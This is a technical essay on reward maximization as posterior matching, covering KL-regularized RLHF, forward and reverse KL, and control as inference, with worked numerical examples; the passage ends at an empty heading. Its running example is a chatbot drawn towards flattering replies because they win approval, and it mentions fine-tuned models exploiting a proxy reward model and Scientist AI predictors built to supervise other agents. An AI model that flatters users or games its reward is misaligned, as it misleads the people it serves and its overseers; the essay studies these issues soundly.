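# Reward maximization as posterior matching, and whether a posterior target ignores its own consequences

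## Rewards, posteriors and the question between them

Reward maximization and posterior matching are two ways of specifying what a machine-learning system should do. Under reward maximization, a designer scores each possible output, and training adjusts the system to raise its average score. Under posterior matching, the designer supplies a probability distribution over outputs, and training adjusts the system to produce each output with the probability the distribution assigns it. The distribution is a Bayesian posterior, which is a set of starting probabilities revised using evidence.

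For several reward-based methods, the best possible solution is itself a posterior, even though maximizing reward and matching a posterior look like different aims. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) showed this for the method behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is commonly used to fit chatbots to human preferences. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats the posterior as a source of safety. It is designing a predictor whose training target is a Bayesian posterior, and its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes that predictor as having no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about. If training on reward can amount to training towards a posterior, then either some reward-trained systems also lack a stake in their effects, or something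 other than the posterior removes the stake.

### Policies and rewards

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for its opinion of an essay, and the chatbot has only three possible replies: a candid one that lists the faults, a mixed one, and a flattering one. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action or output in each situation, so for this question a policy is three probabilities that add up to one. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the chatbot gives the candid reply with probability 0.5, the mixed reply with probability 0.3 and the flattering reply with probability 0.2.

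A *trajectory* is a complete sequence of states and actions. For a robot crossing a room, it might include every position and movement. For a language model, each action adds a word or part of a word, and the trajectory ends with the finished reply. Korbak and colleagues treat the finished text as a single output, which is enough for the essay example.

A *reward* is a number that scores an output or a trajectory. Let the reward be 1 if the student is satisfied and 0 otherwise, and suppose the candid reply satisfies 20% of students, the mixed reply 50% and the flattering reply 90%. The *expected reward* is the average reward under the policy:

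0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.43

The policy that maximizes this number always flatters, for an average reward of 0.9, because putting any probability on the other two replies lowers the average. Korbak and colleagues point out that whenever one output has the highest reward, the optimal policy produces only that output, which they call distribution collapse. They add that a better reward would not prevent this, because even one that captured human preferences perfectly would still have a single output as its optimum.

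Whether collapse is a fault depends on what the system is for. Korbak and colleagues think a language model should keep its variety, partly because a full distribution carries information about the model's uncertainty. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) takes the opposite position for question answering. It argues that the goal there is a good answer, and that matching a distribution of answers is harder and could even reduce accuracy. Korbak and colleagues partly agree in the case of translation and summarization, where a reader may want only the best version. But this dispute is about which aim gives better outputs, and under either aim a system could give excellent answers and still lean towards those with particular effects.

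### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives. For an output x and evidence E,

P(x | E) = P(x) × P(E | x) / P(E)

P(x) is the *prior*, the probability of x before accounting for the evidence. When the prior is itself a policy, such as the chatbot before fine-tuning, it is also called the reference policy, π0. P(E | x) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence given x. The left-hand side is the *posterior*. The denominator P(E) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all outputs, and it serves only to make the posterior probabilities sum to one.

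Now let the evidence be "the student is satisfied". The satisfaction rates become likelihoods, and the rest is multiplication and division.

| Reply | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Mixed | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Flattering | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.43 | 1.00 |

The sum of 0.43 is also the original policy's expected reward, because with a reward of 1 or 0, expected reward is the probability of the evidence. A chatbot that matches the posterior flatters 42% of the time, up from 20%, but still gives the candid reply in nearly a quarter of cases. Its expected reward is 0.60, between the original policy's 0.43 and the maximizer's 0.9.

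### What it means to match a distribution

Training towards a distribution requires a measure of how far the model still is from it. The usual choice is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), which for two distributions p and q is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The sum is over all outputs, and the divergence is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so there are two ways to compare a model with its target. Forward KL puts the target first and averages over outputs drawn from the target, while reverse KL puts the model first and averages over outputs drawn from the model.

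Language-model pre-training already works by matching a distribution. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard pre-training loss, which penalizes a model for giving low probability to real text, equals the forward KL from the data to the model plus the entropy of the data. That entropy doesn't depend on the model, so minimizing the loss means matching the model to the data as closely as possible.

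The direction of the divergence matters when a model cannot match its target exactly. We compare two faulty policies, using the posterior in the table as the target and listing probabilities in the order candid, mixed, flattering.

| Policy | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Never candid: 0, 0.45, 0.55 | infinite | 0.26 |
| Candid too often: 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Forward KL is infinite for the policy that never gives the candid reply. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the target's probabilities weight the sum, so the penalty is infinite when a model rules out anything the target allows. Researchers call this behaviour mass-covering. The same policy is the better of the two under reverse KL, which doesn't directly penalise a model for outputs it never produces. Reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" because a model trained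 on it tends to concentrate on some of the likely outputs and drop the rest. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) identifies reverse KL as the divergence implicit in reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers. However, both divergences reach zero only at the target, so a model with enough capacity and perfect training would match the target under either one.

Matching also changes what training rewards. Under reward maximization, the policy's score keeps rising as the flattering reply becomes more probable. Under matching, making that reply more probable brings the policy closer to its target until the probability reaches 42%, and any further increase moves the policy away.

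That ceiling depends on a fixed prior. Huang and colleagues separate methods with a fixed target from methods whose target shifts as the model changes, and they place plain reinforcement learning in the second group. For pass-or-fail rewards, they show that expected reward is a first-order approximation to an objective that matches the current policy conditioned on success. In the essay example, replacing the prior with the posterior and conditioning on satisfaction again raises the probability of the flattering reply from 42% to 63%, and further rounds push it towards 100%. *Posterior target* therefore refers here to the distribution proportional to a fixed prior times a likelihood.

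### Rain and replies

A system estimates the chance of rain tomorrow from past readings. It rains on 30% of days, and the barometer falls on the evening before 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. It fell this evening. Prior times likelihood is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for rain and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for no rain, so the posterior probability of rain is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. A forecast of 0.9 might please farmers and sell more umbrellas, but the calculation doesn't include those effects, so the system's target is 0.63 whatever people do with the answer.

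We can also treat the essay chatbot as a second system that samples replies "given that the user will be satisfied". Its target is also unique and equal to a prior times a likelihood, divided by a constant. Yet flattery became twice as common in that target because flattering replies tend to produce satisfied students. If students had the opposite taste, so that the candid reply satisfied 90% of them and the flattering reply 20%, the posterior would give 0.70 to candour and 0.06 to flattery. The target would change because the replies affect students differently, even though the essay is the same.

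This is a toy version of a familiar problem. Systems trained on human approval often flatter people, as Bengio argued in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), because telling people what they want to hear can score better than telling them the truth. But the arithmetic alone doesn't show that the reply sampler has a goal. One can also read its target as a description of which replies are correlated with satisfaction, as a falling barometer is with rain.

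The two systems differ in several ways. The rain estimator reports a probability, while the chatbot produces a reply. The barometer reading has already been recorded, but the student's satisfaction lies in the future and depends on the reply. The rain estimator's prior is over states of the weather, and the chatbot's is over its own possible outputs. The contrast shows that two posterior targets can behave very differently towards consequences, but it does not show which of these differences is responsible.

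### Why the answer matters

Part of the safety argument for LawZero's Scientist AI design rests on using a posterior as the training target. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the system estimates the probability of statements such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". It starts from a prior over causal models of the world and conditions on a fixed dataset. The training objective must have the resulting posterior as its only minimum. Bengio and colleagues regard the posterior as an honest reference point because it has "no separate reporting policy or downstream objective".

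The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), argues that if each question has exactly one correct probability, a perfectly trained system cannot choose a different answer to influence the world. It concedes that real training only approximates this optimum. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a test for goals, which is whether a system prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. By this test, a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no goal, but it would have one if its designers counted errors on a chosen class double.

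Bengio and colleagues say that a posterior target alone is not enough to prevent hidden goals in practice, and they also forbid any training signal that rewards or selects a predictor for the consequences of deploying its answers. Their formal property, consequence-invariance, requires predictions to keep their values under certain relabellings of the future. Their case also relies on dangerous predictors being rare and on a guardrail that withholds risky answers. Their case does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor.

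The practical use of such a predictor is to supervise other AI systems. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes deploying a software patch, and the predictor forecasts the likely consequences. A supervisor that skewed its forecasts to bring about some result would be worse than having no supervisor. Canada and Germany are backing the idea with 300 million Canadian dollars for LawZero, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

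A target has *consequence-independence* if it does not favour outputs because of what they bring about. One could argue that every posterior target has this property. On this view, the target is a fixed, unique distribution, so a system that matches it has nothing to gain from a more extreme output, and the target contains no term for how much anyone wants an outcome. Anyone who holds this view must then explain the essay chatbot's lean towards flattery by the question it was asked, without appealing to any stake in the outcome.

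The rival answer is that consequence-independence holds only when the system's own outputs cannot affect the evidence. On this view, the rain estimator has the property because its estimates cannot change the barometer reading, and Bayes' rule would not secure it for a system conditioned on an event that its replies help to cause. A defender of this answer can easily account for the flattery, but must say exactly when an output counts as affecting the evidence, including when a forecast changes the event it is about. The choice between the answers matters to designers. If the posterior form is sufficient, they can secure the property by choosing the right kind of objective. If it is not, they could keep every equation the same and still lose the property by conditioning on the wrong event.

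## KL-regularized reward maximization and RLHF as conditioning

Maximizing reward makes the essay chatbot flatter everyone, while conditioning it on the student being satisfied still gives other replies some probability. KL-regularized reinforcement learning connects these two procedures. It maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy, and the optimal policy is a posterior. The proof takes a few lines of algebra. It is harder to determine whether the factor in the likelihood's place is really a likelihood, and whether real training reaches the posterior.

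### From a penalty to a posterior

The score of a policy π is its expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the prior π0:

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) ln [π(x) / π0(x)]

The weight β, called the *temperature*, sets how much extra reward justifies a given departure from the prior. The penalty is a reverse KL divergence.

Taking −β outside a single sum gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) { ln [π(x) / π0(x)] − r(x)/β }

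Since r(x)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(x)/β), the two terms in the braces merge into one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) ln [π(x) / (π0(x) exp(r(x)/β))]

This would be a KL divergence if the denominators π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) added up to one. They generally don't, so let Z be their sum and divide by it:

π*(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(x) exp(r(x)/β)

Each denominator is then Z times π*(x). The factor Z contributes the same ln Z for every output, which leaves

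J(π) = β ln Z − β D(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only policy with the highest score. The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, with π0 as the prior, exp(r(x)/β) in place of the likelihood, and Z in place of P(E).

The identity requires Z to be finite and the policy to give no probability to outputs that the prior rules out, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) explains. It then holds for every such policy, not only the best one. As Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, this means that among the policies a given neural network can represent, the one with the highest score is also the closest to π* in reverse KL.

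### Three replies at two temperatures

Let the reward for each reply be its satisfaction rate, which is 0.2 for the candid reply, 0.5 for the mixed one and 0.9 for the flattering one. The prior is still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At β = 0.5, the factors exp(r/β) are 1.49, 2.72 and 6.05. Multiplying them by the prior gives 0.75, 0.82 and 1.21, which add up to Z = 2.77. At β = 0.1, the factors are about 7, 148 and 8,103, and Z is about 1,669.

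| Temperature | Candid | Mixed | Flattering | Expected reward | KL from prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β → ∞ | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.971 | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| β → 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.61 |

We can check the identity at β = 0.5, where the best possible score, β ln Z, is 0.51. A chatbot that always flatters gets a reward of 0.9 minus a penalty of 0.5 × 1.61, which gives a score of about 0.10. The identity gives the same score, because that chatbot is 0.83 nats from π*, and 0.51 − 0.5 × 0.83 is also about 0.10. The original chatbot has no penalty and scores 0.43. At this temperature, the pure reward maximizer therefore scores lower than the chatbot with no fine-tuning.

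The limits are clearest in terms of odds. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two outputs under the target, which cancels Z:

π*(x₁) / π*(x₂) = π0(x₁) / π0(x₂) × exp((r(x₁) − r(x₂)) / β)

The prior odds of flattery against candour are 0.4. At β = 0.5 the exponential is about 4, which raises the odds to 1.6, and at β = 0.1 it is about 1,100, which raises them to 439. As β grows, the exponential approaches 1 and the posterior approaches the prior. As β shrinks to zero, the odds in favour of the better-rewarded output grow without limit, and all the probability moves to the outputs with the highest reward.

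When several replies tie for the highest reward, the target approaches a single distribution as the penalty weight β shrinks toward zero, but removing the penalty leaves infinitely many reward maximizers. Suppose an automatic check gives the mixed and flattering replies a reward of 1 and the candid reply a reward of 0. As β shrinks, the target approaches 0.6 for the mixed reply and 0.4 for the flattering one, which keeps their prior ratio of three to two. Dymetman proves that with a pass-or-fail reward, the limit is the prior conditioned on passing. If β is exactly zero, a chatbot earns a perfect score whether it always gives the mixed reply, always flatters, or blends the two in any proportion.

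### The two stages of RLHF

RLHF applies this objective to a reward learned from people. Korbak (2024) writes out both stages in the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences*.

In the first stage, annotators see two replies to the same conversation and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score such that the difference between two scores predicts the choice. Training raises the average of

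ln σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

and x₁ is the reply that the annotator preferred. If the flattering reply scores 0.9 and the candid one 0.2, the model predicts that people will prefer the flattering reply 67% of the time.

In the second stage, developers freeze the reward model and fine-tune the language model to raise its average score, minus a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. The equivalence with a posterior applies only to this stage. Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given, and warn that it is a proxy for what people want and that a fine-tuned model can learn to exploit it.

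Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so the first stage can't distinguish a set of rewards from the same set with 5 added to each. The second stage doesn't need to distinguish them, because adding 5 to every reward multiplies the posterior's numerator and Z by the same factor, which cancels.

### The argument for calling it inference

Korbak and colleagues begin with distribution collapse, which they say would occur even if training explored every possible text. They cite reports of lost fluency and variety in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation.

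Korbak and colleagues derive the KL penalty, which developers usually defend on practical grounds as a way to keep the text fluent. They introduce an *optimality variable* O, an invented event that occurs with probability exp(r(x)) given a text x. Here they take β = 1 and assume that rewards are never positive. They then seek the distribution of texts given that O occurs.

Nobody can compute that posterior exactly for a large language model, because Z is a sum over every possible text. *Variational inference* is a standard way around the problem. It picks a family of manageable distributions and looks for the member closest to the posterior, by raising a lower bound on ln P(O = yes). For this problem the bound is

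Σ π(x) r(x) − D(π‖π0)

which is the KL-regularized objective at β = 1. The gap between the bound and ln P(O = yes) is D(π‖π*). In the essay example, let the reward be the logarithm of the satisfaction rate, so that O means "the student is satisfied". The probability of O under the original policy is 0.43, and its logarithm is −0.84. The original policy gives a bound of −1.03. The posterior closes the gap completely.

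On this view, fine-tuning consists of two separate tasks. *Modelling* means choosing the target distribution, and *inference* means getting samples from it. Exponentiating a reward is one way to build a target, and a filter is another. Suppose a dialogue system must never curse. The target is

π*(x) = π0(x) b(x) / Z

where b(x) is 1 if x contains no curse and 0 if it contains one. (Korbak and colleagues print these two values the wrong way round, and the thesis repeats the slip.) Cursing texts then have probability zero, and all other texts keep their relative probabilities. Inference can use fine-tuning, but it can also use rejection sampling, which generates texts from the original model and discards those that fail. This separates two kinds of failure, since a designer can choose the wrong target or can miss the right one. Whether a system has a reason to prefer certain consequences is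 first of all a matter of modelling, because it depends on which outputs the target favours and why.

A sceptic could say that all this is still reward maximization, with the penalty folded into an adjusted reward:

r′(x) = r(x) + β ln [π0(x) / π(x)]

Korbak answers that this is not a standard reinforcement-learning objective, because the adjusted reward depends on the policy and changes during training. At β = 0.5, the essay chatbot's three replies start with adjusted rewards equal to their raw rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. At the optimum, all three have an adjusted reward of 0.51, so making any of them more likely would gain nothing.

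Korbak and colleagues describe a "double dissociation" in which reinforcement learning without divergence minimization leads to degenerate text, while divergence minimization without reinforcement learning works well. Their example of the latter is Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes forward KL to a target and gets results comparable to those of KL-regularized training. Minimizing forward KL is not equivalent to reinforcement learning because forward KL averages over the target's outputs. They conclude that divergence minimization, rather than reward maximization, accounts for the success of KL-regularized training.

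The argument shows only that a method can keep text varied without maximizing reward. Both descriptions of KL-regularized training are true because J(π) = β ln Z − β D(π‖π*), so experiments on other methods can't refute either one. Matching a posterior also doesn't guarantee variety. At β = 0.1, the essay chatbot matches its posterior perfectly and flatters 97% of the time.

### Whether the stipulated evidence is evidence

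The rain estimator conditions on an observed barometer reading and takes its likelihoods from past records. In KL-regularized training, the designer assumes that O is "yes" rather than observing it, and chooses exp(r/β) as the likelihood of "yes". Korbak and colleagues also describe the evidence as an assumption, namely that the model is optimal.

One can argue that conditioning doesn't require an observation. If we draw replies from the original chatbot, show each to a student, and keep those that satisfy the student, the kept replies follow the posterior exactly. This takes an average of 1/0.43, or about 2.3, draws for each reply kept. The posterior then describes a real subset of what the original chatbot would have produced. This argument is good when O names a definite event, such as satisfying a student or passing a check, but weaker when the reward is only a score. A designer can always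 invent an event to match the score by running a lottery that accepts each output with probability proportional to exp(r/β), but the result is evidence only of the designer's scoring rule.

The scale of the factors is a smaller difficulty. At β = 0.5 the flattering reply has a factor of 6.05, which can't be a probability. Subtracting the highest reward from all three rewards turns the factors into 0.25, 0.45 and 1, and leaves the posterior unchanged because Bayes' rule uses only the ratios between likelihoods. The same step works for any reward with an upper limit. Subtracting a larger number would give smaller likelihoods and the same posterior, so the probability of O is arbitrary, unlike the probability of a falling barometer, which is a fact about the weather.

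The temperature β is a bigger problem for this interpretation, because in ordinary conditioning the evidence fixes the likelihood and nobody chooses how strongly to update. Korbak and colleagues correctly point out that β can be absorbed into the reward, but the designer still chooses the strength of the evidence. If the reward is again the logarithm of the satisfaction rate, the target at β = 1 is the ordinary posterior. At β = 0.5 each satisfaction rate is squared, which gives the same 63% flattery as conditioning twice. This is the correct posterior if two students read the same reply and independently like it. At β = 0.1 the target corresponds to ten satisfied students, and flattery exceeds 99%. Lowering β therefore changes the target as if more evidence had been gathered, even when there is no new evidence.

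With a pass-or-fail reward, β does have a natural interpretation. The target is the original model conditioned on passing a faulty check that passes every good output and wrongly passes a bad one with probability exp(−1/β). That probability is 14% at β = 0.5 and close to zero at β = 0.1. Dymetman still considers β a poor way to specify behaviour. To get 90% of outputs to pass, β must be about 0.23 if the original model passes 10% of the time and about twice that if it passes half the time. If the original model already passes 90% of the time, the target is the original model itself. He suggests fixing the pass rate and calculating β from it. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view gives limited guidance on choosing such settings.

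"Likelihood" is therefore an accurate name for the factor's role in the formula, and in the case of a filter it is fully accurate. But the factor doesn't represent anything learned about the world. A posterior for rain can be checked against the weather, and a forecaster who picks the wrong likelihoods will be wrong about how often it rains. The reply sampler's posterior depends on which event the designer chooses, and the mathematics allows any choice. The event could be a fact about the text or a future outcome that the text will help cause.

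### Forward and reverse KL in fine-tuning

A divergence in fine-tuning can measure the policy's distance from the prior, as the penalty does, or its distance from the target. Discussions of "forward" and "reverse" divergences often fail to distinguish these two uses.

Changing the direction of the penalty changes the target itself. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a forward KL penalty, D(π0‖π), the optimum becomes

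π(x) = β π0(x) / (Λ − r(x))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. This holds when the prior gives some probability to the best outputs. For the essay chatbot, the two penalties lead to these policies:

| Penalty | β | Candid | Mixed | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Forward KL | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
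| Reverse KL | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.971 |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.86 |

The forward penalty spreads probability more widely at the lower temperature, but it doesn't prevent concentration. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a bound showing that once the reward gap is large enough relative to β, the best strategy gets nearly all the probability under a forward penalty too. The forward penalty also weakens the Bayesian reading, because the factor that multiplies the prior depends on Λ, which itself depends on the prior, whereas an ordinary likelihood doesn't depend on the prior.

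Minimizing the forward KL divergence, D(π*‖π), keeps the same posterior target but changes how training approaches it. Generative Distributional Control does this. The drawback is that the divergence is an average over the target's outputs, which are hard to sample. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) proposes an approximation for reasoning models. The model generates a group of answers to each prompt, the method assigns the group a target distribution based on reward, and training moves the model's probabilities towards that distribution. In practice, the method minimizes squared error instead of forward KL because it is more numerically stable. A cruder approximation filters out the wrong answers and trains on the rest as if they were ordinary text.

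The evidence on which direction works better is mixed, partly because the experiments change different things. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* tests theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. It takes the original model conditioned on correct proofs as the target and varies the divergence between forward and reverse KL. Settings near forward KL solved the most theorems when the model had 256 attempts, while settings near reverse KL were the most accurate on a single attempt. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) instead varied the penalty, on a small model trained for mathematics, and found that reverse KL worked better. The paper attributes this to forward KL keeping the outputs more random than is useful for mathematics. These results are compatible because variety was more useful in the test with 256 attempts than in the mathematics test.

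Developers may not always know which objective they are training on. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, observe that papers differ in the KL direction and estimator they use, and ask which weighting gives the exact gradient of the intended objective. GX-Chen and colleagues add that GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models, may have estimated a forward KL penalty when its designers intended a reverse one. In that case, its optimum would not be the posterior π*.

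### Whether training reaches the target

The gradient of the objective J is −β times the gradient of D(π‖π*), so in principle a small step that increases J also brings the policy closer to the posterior. But models trained this way often lose variety. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write that a model trained on automatically checkable answers usually becomes more accurate on a single attempt but often solves fewer problems than before when given many attempts.

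GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this doesn't necessarily mean training has missed its target, because the target itself may lack that variety. If two answers are equally likely under the prior and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which they describe as a common value, the higher-reward answer is more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other in the target. Two correct answers with equal rewards keep their prior ratio at every β, so if one was much rarer than the other under the prior, it is still much rarer in the target.

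*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the prior gives every output some probability, so does the optimum. This is compatible with the calculation by GX-Chen and colleagues, although it appears to show the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents collapse. The optimum can give an output a probability of one in 10⁴³, which is greater than zero but too small for the output ever to appear in practice.

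The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose is to change the target. They pick one good answer z that is common under the prior, and give every other good answer y the reward

r(z) + β ln [π0(z) / π0(y)]

An answer that is rare under the prior receives a bonus that exactly offsets its rarity, so all good answers end up equally likely. In experiments on language models and on models that generate chemical structures, this improved both quality and variety. A posterior target can therefore be far from ordinary inference, since the "likelihood" here contains the inverse of the prior, included only to cancel the prior.

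Even when the target is varied, a network may be unable to represent it. Dymetman built an example small enough to compute exactly. The outputs are the 27 possible sequences of three symbols from a three-symbol alphabet, and a sequence passes if its first and last symbols match. The original model's sequences pass about 35% of the time. The trainable policy chooses its last symbol based only on the middle one, so it can't reliably match the first.

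As β falls, the ideal target approaches the original model conditioned on passing, which spreads its probability over nine sequences. At β = 0.2, however, the trained policy puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol throughout, and at β = 0.1 it puts 97% on a single sequence. Repeating a symbol is an easy way for this policy to pass. Other policies of the same type come much closer to the ideal target, but the one closest in forward KL passes only 39% of the time, barely more than the original model. Minimizing forward KL therefore preserves variety here by forgoing most of the improvement that training was meant to produce.

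Dymetman also tried a policy that could represent the target. When trained from the original model, the policy still collapsed at low temperatures, because the strong early push towards passing sequences made it settle on a few of them. Starting from a solution at a moderate temperature greatly reduced the problem, so the order of training matters even when the objective and the network are adequate.

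For large models the evidence is less direct, because nobody can list every possible text and compare its probability with the target's. *ARMOR* (2026) reports the KL divergence between the trained and original models in both directions during training. Raising β sharply reduced the reverse KL, which the objective penalizes, while the forward KL fell much more slowly. A model can thus have a low reverse KL from its prior and still drop many of the outputs the prior allowed. In the experiments of *PrAg-PO* (2026), raising β to 0.04 delayed collapse but lowered accuracy. These studies don't establish how far a deployed model is from π*, but they make it unsafe to assume that a model trained on this objective behaves like its posterior.

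### Training without the penalty

Some developers of reasoning models have gone further and removed the KL term. Dymetman cites Liu and colleagues (2025) and Yu and colleagues (2025), who argue that the penalty is too conservative for models that write out long chains of reasoning. A correct answer may be very different from anything the original model tends to write, and the penalty grows with that difference.

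*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards collapse to the expected-reward objective itself. A KL penalty opposes this pressure but does not remove its source. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a theoretical analysis of planning tasks. The variety of outputs keeps falling unless the penalty is used, which preserves some of the original model's variety but lowers training accuracy. The same analysis suggests that developers disagree about the penalty because it helps when the original model is already capable but is a hindrance when that model is weak.

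Without the penalty, the objective doesn't have a posterior as its target. The derivation divides by β, so it doesn't apply when β is zero. As with the tied replies, the objective no longer singles out the prior conditioned on passing. The original model matters only as the starting point for training. Which optimal policy the model ends up near depends on the learning algorithm, the order of the data and when the developers stop training. A safety argument that relies on the form of a posterior target therefore doesn't apply to a model trained this way.

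## Control as inference when actions have uncertain effects

A chatbot's reply stays as written, but a robot that reaches for a cup may grasp it or knock it over, depending partly on chance. Control as inference extends the posterior from a single finished output to a whole trajectory. It attaches an optimality variable to each step and conditions on all of them being "yes". If the effect of every action is certain, the result is the KL-regularized optimum derived in the previous section. When effects depend on chance, exact conditioning and reward maximization lead to different policies, and exact conditioning can get less reward than acting at random.

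The idea has several sources. Emanuel Todorov showed a duality between optimal control and statistical estimation, and Hilbert Kappen and colleagues formulated control as minimizing a KL divergence. Brian Ziebart developed maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and Marc Toussaint used approximate inference to plan robot movements. *Follow the Winners* (2026) traces the idea back to work by Dayan and Hinton in 1997. Levine's tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), brings these approaches together and is the usual reference.

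### States, actions and optimality variables

At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). These probabilities are the *dynamics*. If the agent draws its actions from the prior policy π0, a trajectory τ has probability

p(τ) = p(s₁) × Π π0(a | s) p(s′ | s, a)

where s₁ is the starting state and the product runs over the steps. The model then adds an optimality variable at each step, with

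p(O = yes | s, a) ∝ exp(r(s, a))

The temperature is 1 here, and any other temperature β divides every reward by β. Levine admits that this definition may look arbitrary, and justifies it by the posterior that it produces. Conditioning on "yes" at every step multiplies a trajectory's prior probability by one exponential per step, and the exponentials combine:

p(τ | O = yes at every step) ∝ p(τ) exp(Σ r(s, a))

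This is Bayes' rule with trajectories in place of replies. Suppose each action has only one possible result, every state offers the same number of actions, and the action prior is uniform. Then all feasible trajectories from a given start have the same prior probability, so those with higher total reward have higher posterior probability.

### Working backwards to a policy

An agent chooses only its actions, so it needs a policy and not just a distribution over trajectories. Let m(s, a) be the probability of "yes" at every step from now to the end, given that the agent takes action a in state s. At the last step this is exp(r(s, a)), up to a constant. At earlier steps it also depends on what comes next:

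m(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) m(s′), where m(s) = Σ π0(a | s) m(s, a)

The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. Starting at the last step and working backwards gives every m, and Bayes' rule turns them into a policy:

π(a | s) = π0(a | s) m(s, a) / m(s)

The optimality variables of earlier steps drop out, because once the state is known they carry no further information about the action.

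Logarithms connect this with ordinary reinforcement learning. Let Q(s, a) = ln m(s, a) and V(s) = ln m(s). With deterministic dynamics, the recursion becomes Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), so the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. Standard methods use the same equation, except that they set V to the highest Q available, whereas here V is a softened maximum. With uncertain effects, the recursion is

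Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′))

The last term is the logarithm of an average of exponentials. Levine points out that one very good outcome can dominate that average even when much worse outcomes are more likely.

### A safe act and a gamble

An agent chooses once between a safe act and a gamble. The safe act gives a reward of 1. The gamble gives a reward of 4 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.4. The action prior is uniform and β is 1.

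| Trajectory | Prior | exp(reward) | Prior × exp(reward) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe act, pays 1 | 0.50 | 2.72 | 1.36 | 0.30 |
| Gamble, pays 4 | 0.05 | 54.60 | 2.73 | 0.60 |
| Gamble, pays 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 4.54 | 1.00 |

The literal posterior puts probability 0.70 on the gamble. It also raises the probability of winning, given that the agent gambled, from its true value of 0.10 to 0.60 / 0.70, or about 0.86.

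Both figures are correct as descriptions of a filtered sample. Suppose 10,000 agents choose at random, and a filter keeps each run with probability exp(r − 4). About 500 agents gamble and win, and the filter keeps all of their runs. It keeps about 249 of the 5,000 runs that play safe, and 82 of the 4,500 that gamble and lose. Of the 831 runs kept, 70% are gambles, and 86% of those gambles won.

An agent that uses these figures as a plan does poorly. The accepted runs average a reward of 2.71, but an agent that gambles with probability 0.70 still wins only one gamble in ten. Its average reward is 0.58, less than the 0.70 it would get by choosing at random.

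The posterior is still correct about O. The lottery accepts 11.6% of gambles and 5.0% of safe acts, so gambling is more likely to be accepted. But acceptance is a poor proxy for reward here, because its probability grows exponentially with reward, so a reward of 4 counts about twenty times as much as a reward of 1.

### Holding the dynamics fixed

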